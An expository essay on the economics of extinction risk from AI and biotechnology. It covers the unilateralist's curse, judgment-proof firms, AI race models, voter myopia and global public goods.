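# Extinction risk from technology and the failure of institutions to coordinate against it

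## How one research project can put everyone at risk

For most of human history, only natural events, such as an asteroid strike, could have killed everyone. Nuclear weapons changed that in the twentieth century, and recent literature focuses mostly on two newer fields, artificial intelligence and biology, where researchers can now alter viruses. In both fields, a few people decide whether to go ahead with research that could kill everyone if it went badly enough wrong. Economists have long studied decisions that harm outsiders, but they have written much less about decisions that could harm all of humanity. People who work on the problem disagree about whether markets, courts, elections or treaties could reduce such a risk to a sensible level.

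### Why extinction is not just a bigger disaster

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguishes disasters that humanity can endure from terminal ones. The Black Death and the world wars were endurable in this sense because people survived and rebuilt. Extinction is the clearest example of what he calls an existential risk, a term that also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their prospects.

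Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, put the distinction into a standard formula of welfare economics in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

$$W = \mathbb{E}\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $u(c_t)$ is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time $t$, $\rho$ is the discount rate on the future, and $S_t$ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war or depression lowers consumption for some years, and then consumption recovers. Extinction sets $S_t$ to 0 permanently, so all the wellbeing that would have come afterwards is lost.

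People disagree about how much worse extinction would be than the deaths of everyone now alive. Some hold that only people who exist can be harmed, so extinction is about as bad as eight billion deaths. Others also count the loss of all future lives, which may be far larger. Most people do not seem to hold the second view when first asked. The British Psychological Society describes a study that split 1,251 Britons into five groups and gave each a different version of a thought experiment. The first group compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter of that group thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was worse than the difference between the first and second.

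The practical difficulties are the same on either view. After a disaster with survivors, people hold inquiries and change the rules. Bostrom argues that attitudes to risk developed through long trial and error with hazards such as epidemics, Chernobyl and Bhopal, and that nobody can learn this way from a disaster that kills everyone. Courts and insurers could not compensate anyone either, because nobody would be left. Bostrom adds that it would be foolish to bet on human extinction, since a winner could never collect.

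### Accident, misjudgment and malice

In a research accident, a virus may escape from a laboratory, or an experiment may produce something its designers never wanted. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans.

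In a case of honest misjudgment, researchers carry out their plan as intended, but the plan is bad. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people who set off the bomb had to rely on what was known then. Such knowledge can be incomplete. In March 1954, another team of bomb designers predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their model had left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

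Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo in an argument about why very low risk estimates deserve suspicion. What a safety report provides is the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. Write $r$ for the risk that the report states, $q$ for the chance that its argument is flawed, and $s$ for the chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk that a reader should reckon with is then

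$$(1-q)\,r + q\,s.$$

A report might put the risk of catastrophe from an experiment at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The first probability is reasonable: Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. The second is a guess, and a flaw in the argument doesn't necessarily mean the experiment is dangerous. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, ran for five years on a flawed safety argument. When Max Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they put the risk below one in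 a trillion per year.

Malice gets the most attention as a route to extinction, though few people would want to cause it. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that most terrorists and hostile states have no use for extinction, since a movement that wants territory or power needs people to rule. The remaining candidates include apocalyptic sects, ecological extremists who want humans gone, killers who want as many victims as possible, and people who believe that reducing suffering is all that matters ethically. FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, argues that the capability to cause extinction currently lies with large institutions rather than lone individuals.

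The World Health Organization's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* similarly distinguishes accidents, inadvertent misuse and deliberate misuse. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists that follows the WHO's approach, has a separate heading for the risk of publishing information that makes harm easier, which a scientist may do with good intentions. The distinctions matter because each risk needs different precautions. Air filters and protective suits prevent some accidents, and vetting keeps out some malicious people, but these measures don't stop a careful, well-meaning team from acting on a wrong calculation.

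### Many small risks

Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each run a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year of setting off a catastrophe that kills everyone. Any one of them looks very safe, because on its own it would operate for about 69,000 years before the chance of disaster reached one half. But the chance that all 1,000 get through a year without a catastrophe is $0.99999^{1000}$, or about 99%, so the total risk is about 1% a year. The chance that they all get through a century is $0.99999^{100{,}000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of extinction is about 63%.

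*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a general formula. If $E$ actors each have a yearly probability $P$ of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving $y$ years is $(1-P)^{Ey}$, and the median survival time is roughly $0.7/(E \times P)$ years. For the 1,000 laboratories, that is 70 years. The median depends only on the product of $E$ and $P$, so it would stay the same if every laboratory became ten times safer while their number grew tenfold. Torres makes a similar calculation for accidents alone. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, there would be a 99% chance of somebody pressing it within the decade.

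These totals depend heavily on the worst actor. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) takes 2,755 actors with a yearly risk of one in a million each, which gives a median of 251 years. If just one of them has a 15% risk instead, the median drops to 4.2 years. An inspector who raised standards at the other 2,754 but missed that one would barely reduce the total risk.

Sotos assumes that the actors behave independently, that their number and their risk stay constant, and that the first trigger always succeeds. If the number of laboratories grew by 2% a year, his formula for growth would cut the median from 70 years to about 44. Defences would lengthen it, and so would near misses, which he leaves out. A frightening escape in year ten would presumably make the other 999 laboratories more careful.

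The independence assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain kind of experiment is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that it is harmless everywhere and a 10% chance that each laboratory runs a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. The average risk per laboratory is still 1 in 100,000, and the total for the first year is still about 1%. Over a century, though, the chance of extinction is about 10% rather than 63%, because there is a 90% chance that the experiment was never dangerous. The 63% figure holds only if the small yearly risk is real and persists throughout the century. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" starts from the worry that some future technology will put humanity in that position.

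### The unilateralist's curse

So far each actor's risk has been a given number. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines how such risks arise among people who all mean well. In one example, a team of vaccine researchers accidentally makes an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish. One believes that publication will help those who build defences, and he makes the decision for everyone by mentioning the discovery at a conference.

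In their model, $N$ agents each consider a project whose true value to the common good is $V^*$. Nobody knows $V^*$. Each agent sees an estimate equal to $V^*$ plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors and the project is in fact harmful, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

$$1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

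Suppose that each agent proceeds if it estimates the project's value to be positive. If the true value is −1 and the agents' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly proceeds about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about half with four agents and above 80% with ten.

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a project safe, the chance that all ten get it right is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. This can happen even when no group is greedy or reckless and their estimates are unbiased on average, because the most optimistic group decides, whatever the average estimate is. The more groups there are, the further the most optimistic estimate is likely to lie above the truth. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends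 to be the one who has most overvalued the goods. Good projects don't have the same problem, since some group will nearly always see their merit.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The opposite of the unilateralist's curse occurs when any one party can block a step, as with a veto at the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic party then decides, and good proposals fail too often.

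Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the agents pool their data and reasoning, which may bring them to agree. But this takes time, the agents may not know of one another, and in the HIV case sharing the information is itself the danger. Each agent can instead correct for the curse on her own by asking what the project would be worth if her estimate were the most favourable, since only then does her decision make a difference. In a version of the model where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, each of two agents should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Few people can do that calculation for a real project, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose norms of deference, summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought." An agent may go on believing that the majority is wrong but leaves the decision to existing law, to a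 vote, or to her best guess at how a vote would go.

If the ten groups in the example vote, and a project needs six approvals to go ahead, the chance of a wrong approval falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. Requiring only one other group to agree lowers it to 26%.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse in its full form afflicts only people who naively follow their own impression. Someone who realises that her choice matters only if everybody else has declined will take their silence as evidence and hesitate. But she can't always abstain, because if everyone reasons that way, the silence carries no information. The stable outcome is for each agent with a favourable impression to proceed only some of the time. With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time, that probability should be about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful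 project then goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone is naive and about 2% under a majority vote. Rational caution by agents acting alone therefore helps much less than consulting the others, at least when a wrongful launch and a missed opportunity count as equally bad. If the project could cause extinction, an agent should require far more confidence before going ahead.

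These figures assume that the groups make independent errors. If the ten groups rely on the same faulty safety study, they go wrong together, and the chance that somebody proceeds is 10% instead of 65%. The curse nearly disappears, but voting also gives almost no protection, because all ten would vote yes and the risk would stay at 10% instead of falling to 1 in 7,000. Real groups that read the same journals presumably fall between these two cases. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), covers other departures from the model. Shared optimism makes even a single agent dangerous. If errors can only be so large, nobody starts a sufficiently bad project, however many agents consider it. Self-interest adds another source of error, since what benefits the agent may harm everyone else.

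Some critics think the worry is misplaced. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom's group replies that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that older societies were so deferential that a push towards unilateral action did them good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives what seems the better answer by asking what happens after the optimist acts. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because it will go through years of trials before it is prescribed. Later checks of that kind catch most errors in science and business. Armstrong expects the curse to cause problems where such checks are missing: in new technologies, in badly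 regulated fields, and with rare but enormous harms, such as those from research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. The mavericks' good record comes from a world in which others could undo the failures, so it gives little reassurance about mistakes that would kill everyone.

### Externalities and public goods

Bostrom and colleagues assume agents who care about everyone equally, which is not how most decisions about research are made. One problem is what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it, such as smoke from a factory. A laboratory that runs a small risk of killing everyone imposes that risk on the entire world, while its staff and backers bear only their own tiny share.

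A public good, such as national defence, benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Leigh, in an Australian Treasury lecture, and Bostrom both observe that human survival is a global public good. A country that pays to make its laboratories safer protects every other country too, so each country has a reason to hope that another will pay.

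## Why free markets leave the risk unpriced

Companies have much the same reason as countries to leave safety to others. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh explains this with a simple model in which the probability of extinction, $p$, depends on two things:

$$p = p(A, D), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial A} > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial D} < 0.$$

Here $A$ is the stock of dangerous capability and $D$ is the stock of defensive capacity. In biology, $A$ includes cheaper DNA synthesis and easier pathogen design, while $D$ includes rapid diagnostics, secure laboratories and vaccine methods that adapt quickly to a new disease. In AI, $A$ includes more powerful and more autonomous models. $D$ includes safety research, testing, and institutions willing to slow a release when warning signs appear. Effort to reduce the risk, $M$, can work through either stock:

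$$\frac{dp}{dM} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial A}\frac{\partial A}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial p}{\partial D}\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}.$$

Such effort slows the growth of $A$ and adds to $D$, so both terms lower the risk.

A company that adds to $A$ can sell the result. If it adds to $D$, most of the benefit goes to rivals, strangers and future generations, whom it can't charge. Leigh writes this as $MSB(M) > MPB(M)$, meaning that a little more effort benefits everyone together more than it benefits the firm making it. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. If each of 8 billion lives counts for $1 million, the measure is worth $8 billion to the world. A firm worth $300 billion would lose at most its own value, so the measure is worth at most $300,000 to its owners. They would reject it even though its benefit to the world is 800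 times its cost.

Markets do supply some kinds of safety. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Buyers avoid a power tool that injures its users, so the maker has a reason to fix it even without lawsuits. But refusing to buy from a reckless laboratory doesn't make someone less likely to die in a pandemic it causes.

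### Why the people at risk cannot buy safety

One proposed solution is for the people at risk to bargain with whoever creates the risk. The economist Ronald Coase made the classic case for this in 1960, arguing that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which rights, the parties will strike every deal that benefits them both. Suppose a laboratory's work exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The laboratory needs her consent, and she would accept $1,000 to bear the risk. If the work is worth $5,000 to the laboratory, the two can agree on a payment between $1,000 and $5,000. If it is worth only $500, the work stops, so in both cases the laboratory takes the neighbour's risk into account.

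Bargaining fails with 8 billion neighbours, whoever holds the right. If the laboratory needs everyone's consent and pays each person $1,000, it owes $8 trillion. Even a project worth $20 trillion would probably fail, because each person could veto it. Some would refuse at any price, and the last to sign could demand most of the remaining $12 trillion.

Suppose instead that the laboratory may go ahead unless others pay it to stop. If the project is worth $1 billion to its owners, 12.5 cents from each person would be enough to compensate them, and each person would gain safety worth $1,000. But no single person's contribution determines whether the project stops, so each person does better by leaving the others to pay. If the money were raised anyway, other laboratories would have a reason to announce dangerous projects of their own.

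The two sides would also need to agree roughly on the size of the risk. Insurers can price house fires because they can estimate the annual chance, about 1 in 300, from long records. No such records exist for extinction. A laboratory that puts the risk at one in a million would offer each neighbour $1, while neighbours who put it at 1 in 1,000 would ask for $1,000.

Many of the people with the most at stake have not been born. As Leigh points out, they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate the living for protecting them. Their interests count only as far as people alive today care about them. Someone who believes that only existing people can be harmed won't see this as a market failure, but the other obstacles to pricing the risk remain.

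### When the damage exceeds what anyone can pay

Where bargaining is impractical, courts often take its place. A driver cannot negotiate with every pedestrian in advance, but he knows he may have to pay for any injury he causes. This works only if he has the money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls injurers "judgment proof" if they cannot fully pay what a court finds they owe.

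Let $x$ be a firm's spending on care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident, $h$ the harm and $y$ the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises $x + p(x)h$. If the firm has to pay for all the harm it does, but $y$ is smaller than $h$, it will instead minimise

$$x + p(x)\,y.$$

It therefore stops spending on care too early, because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for.

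According to Trout, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. Suppose a firm worth that much considers a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $1 million per life, the deaths would amount to a loss of $8,000 trillion, so the expected harm is $8 trillion. A court could take at most the firm's $300 billion, so liability costs the firm at most $300 million in expectation, or about one part in 27,000 of the expected harm. If the plan promised $1 billion in profit, the owners would still expect to gain from it. Even the $300 million assumes that a court still exists to collect it, so if everyone dies, the firm pays nothing.

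Greater wealth would hardly change this, because even a firm worth $30 trillion could pay for less than 0.5% of the harm.

Judgment-proofness also affects ordinary industries. According to the American Economic Association, a Texas law in 2001 required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance against damage that their own assets could not cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then produced less and had substantially better environmental outcomes. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Many small drillers had apparently been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for all the damage they caused.

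Trout describes an opposite effect that the economist Randolph Beard noticed. When a firm that would lose everything in an accident pays for precautions, it is partly spending money that would otherwise go to victims as compensation, so precautions cost the firm less. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, however, the discount is only a tenth of a cent per dollar.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that the main problem in AI is that developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, while many start-ups probably could not. He also suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. His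 argument concerns disasters that insurers and courts would survive, and no firm could pay damages for extinction. But he is probably right that having more money to pay claims would do little to reduce the pressure on firms to stay ahead of competitors.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure as a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

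A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

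$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that expression exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. A high $\mu$ leads to more, because cutting corners then gains a team little compared with skill.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

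| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it lets teams see when taking a risk might help them win. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. More teams usually mean more danger, but if capability matters enough, a larger field reduces the risk by making a weak team less likely to win. With $\mu = 5$, where $\mu$ measures the importance of capability,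 and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In this model, a single team with no rivals would choose full safety, so competition causes all of the danger. The teams fully account for the harm a disaster would do to them, yet they still accept a large risk of one.

Later models change several of these results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. In their race between two states with scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

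$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if $m = 1$ and a 99% chance if $m = 50$. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities turns out to be safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because states often discover that they are far apart and stop competing so hard. The wartime atomic bomb project shows how ignorance can drive a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

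In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race with more developers is more likely to include at least one who ignores safety and therefore wins. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the reckless developer need not have misjudged anything. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a more hopeful result for states that are only moderately hostile, where the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The teams in Armstrong's model also cannot stay out of the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments can choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing to a rival is much less bad than losing control of the technology, self-interest can favour the pause.

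### The reasons firms have to be careful

People who run laboratories don't want to die in a disaster they cause, so firms have some reason to be careful even without the threat of lawsuits. That reason is weak when the risk to each person is small. An employee who values their life at $1 million would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for $1,000, and one who values it at $10 million would accept it for $10,000. A rich company can easily pay that in salary or shares to the few thousand people whose work it needs, without compensating the rest of humanity.

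Concern for humanity may not slow people down either. Trout argues that leading figures in AI seem to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's fate. Someone who believes this and distrusts the other contestants may think that going faster is the responsible thing to do.

Reputation gives developers a stronger incentive to prevent accidents that people survive. An AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident could damage the whole industry, so every developer has an interest in preventing one. But each developer bears only part of that damage and would like its rivals to do the expensive safety research. If the same precautions prevent both small accidents and extinction, reputation helps with extinction too, but it gives developers no reason to guard against a danger that produces no smaller accidents first.

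Evidence from other industries is mixed on how competition affects the care companies take. Trout cites one study that found that concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and later work that contradicts it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can increase it.

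A firm also wants to keep its future profits, but the $300 billion valuation in the example above already includes the profits that investors expect, so the 1 in 1,000 risk still costs the owners only $300 million. The wish to survive can even make a firm less careful. According to research by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that Trout discusses, firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from accidents may take more care than is efficient, while those that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor profits take less care than being judgment-proof would alone predict. OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 by one estimate, which suggests that running out of money is a serious worry for some AI developers.

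In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when future profits would be enough to make two competing firms slow down. Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of that maximum. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a rate $\beta$. If the yearly risk $\lambda$ is constant, the outcome depends on two thresholds, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$.

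Suppose $\alpha$ is 20% a year, $\beta$ is 10%, and safety advances at half speed. Profits grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and about 5% if both keep pace with safety. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so the firms prefer it as long as the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%. At 4% a year, the chance of disaster within a decade is about one in three. Two well-informed firms that cared only about profit would accept that risk, and they wouldn't want an agreement that kept them both from racing.

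Between 5% and 10%, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety. They can do so if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to race, both race. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted some of the harm to society.

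Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. A developer may have a much stronger model than the one it sells, and the longer it keeps this secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay in detection makes mutual restraint impossible. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which firms can stop for good but neither knows whether its rival is the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

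At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get.

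## Why elections and sovereign states do not correct it

A firm that would slow down only if its rivals did needs someone with the power to slow them all down. Governments can do this within their own borders because they can tax, ban and imprison. They use these powers to provide goods such as national defence, which few people would pay for voluntarily. Whether they would use them against a small risk of extinction depends partly on what voters reward and partly on what other governments do.

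### What voters reward

Suppose that one of two candidates would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. At the earlier figure of $1 million per life, her victory would be worth $8 billion to people now alive. A voter who studied the subject and changed his vote might have a 1 in 8 million chance of deciding the election, so his effort would be worth about $1,000 to humanity. The benefit to his own safety would be worth about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Andrew Leigh also argues, without numbers, in his Australian Treasury lecture that one person has so little influence over global risks that studying them is hardly worthwhile. A public-spirited voter might study them anyway, but until he has studied extinction risk, he has little reason to choose it over everything else he could study.

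Judging governments by results saves voters from having to study policy, but it works poorly for prevention, because a government that tightens access to dangerous pathogens succeeds when nothing happens. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a government that ignores it for a four-year term has about a 96% chance of looking just as good as one that removed it entirely, and in the other 4% of cases there is no later election in which voters could hold it responsible.

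Natural disasters give voters far more chances to learn, yet even there they seem to reward the wrong thing. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. For county $c$ and election $t$, they estimated

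$$V_{ct} = \alpha + \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}.$$

Here $V$ is the vote share of the president's party, and $D$, $R$ and $P$ are damage, relief and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years, on a logarithmic scale. The term $\gamma_c$ controls for constant differences between counties, and $\eta_t$ controls for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, so the estimates are based on changes within counties.

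Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the incumbent party's vote share, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending did not produce a similar gain. Its coefficient was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, compared with 0.454 for relief. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for preparedness is only about 0.07, so even a modest reward from voters is unlikely.

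Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of disaster preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over all future years. Given its standard error, the first figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the $1 spent. The figure is also an average, so new projects might prevent less damage per dollar than past ones. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

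Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so forgetfulness alone does not explain how voters behaved. Relief spending won votes when it went to individuals but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. That is a bad sign for extinction risk, since a lower chance of extinction is also a shared benefit.

Political scientists disagree about whether results of this kind show that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that rational voters may also react to events outside a politician's control, because such events let them learn how good the politician is. By the same reasoning, people learn more about a president from quick payments after a flood than from a levee that has yet to hold back any water. Voters may therefore be rational, but the president still has no electoral reason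 to build the levee. A more serious doubt is that preparedness spending came to less than a dollar per American per year, which may have been too little for voters to notice. However, Healy and Malhotra looked for an electoral reward for larger projects and found none.

Voters support prevention when a recent disaster has made the danger vivid. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the money would not directly help it. This support can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. In mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection first. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of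 it.

The Center for Health Security (2022) gives similar examples from other fields. The anthrax attacks of 2001 gave people a concrete case of a deliberate outbreak, and a standoff between the United States and North Korea revived interest in nuclear winter. Nobody can learn from extinction itself, so voters would have to learn from smaller disasters, which isn't always enough. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all came before COVID-19, yet Leigh notes that many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020.

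### People who cannot vote

By Leigh's figures, about 100 billion people have lived so far, and trillions more could follow if humanity survives. Those future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote. Officials may consider them in cost-benefit analysis, but economists commonly discount the future at 3 to 5% a year, which gives them very little weight. Leigh points out that, at 5%, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

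The unborn cannot vote, but this may matter less for extinction than for public debt. Debt can benefit the living at the expense of the unborn, whereas both groups have an interest in avoiding extinction. A government that protected its living citizens well would also protect their descendants at no extra cost. In the example of the two candidates, the entire $8 billion benefit went to people already alive, yet voters had almost no reason to seek it out.

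Living people and future generations have conflicting interests when a risky technology offers a benefit that the living can't wait for. Suppose a technology would add ten years to everyone's life but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and researchers could remove the risk by waiting 50 years. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years would lose about five months of expected life to the risk and gain almost ten years. She would probably vote to go ahead, since she may be dead before the safe version arrives. People born a century from now would get the technology either way, so going ahead early would expose them to the 1% risk for no benefit. Voters who care only about themselves would therefore accept too much risk even if they were well informed, at least in the view of anyone who thinks that future lives count.

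### Whether democracy is to blame

Three claims about governments are easy to confuse: that democracies handle the risk of extinction badly, that all governments do, and that no single government could handle it alone even if it tried. Each claim needs different evidence, and a country could fix its elections completely without gaining any power over laboratories in other countries.

Healy and Malhotra studied one democracy and did not compare it with a dictatorship. Rulers who don't face elections can plan further ahead, but they can also hide bad news more easily. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret. This prevented other countries from protecting themselves, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. China had no legal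 duty to report SARS, because the international rules of the time required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Neither this case nor American flood spending proves that one system is worse than the other.

The case that all governments do too little rests on free-riding, which would occur even if every voter were perfectly informed. A safety measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $8 billion to the world, but only about $340 million to Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. If the measure cost $1 billion, a government that cared only about Americans would reject it, whether or not that government was elected.

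Governments are still much better placed than firms. The firm in the earlier example rejected such a measure at a cost of $10 million, but the United States would gain $340 million from it and should be glad to pay. New Zealand, with about 5 million people, would gain only $5 million and would have to hope that someone else paid. Barrett puts the general rule in terms of the cost $C$ of a public good and the benefits $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_N$ to each country, from largest to smallest. If

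$$B_1 > C,$$

one country has reason enough to provide the good by itself, as the United States had with polio vaccines. If $B_1$ is below $C$ but the sum of all the benefits is above it, the good is worth having and no country will pay for it alone, so several must agree to share the cost.

### One permissive country

Some goods are beyond the reach of any one country, however rich, so money is not the only obstacle. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine how much of the good everyone gets. One capable country or a small group can provide a single-best-effort good, such as the invention of a vaccine, for everyone. An aggregate-effort good depends on the total of all countries' efforts, so avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions helps equally whichever country does it. A weakest-link good depends on the states that contribute the least.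 Mutual restraint means agreeing on what states should not do.

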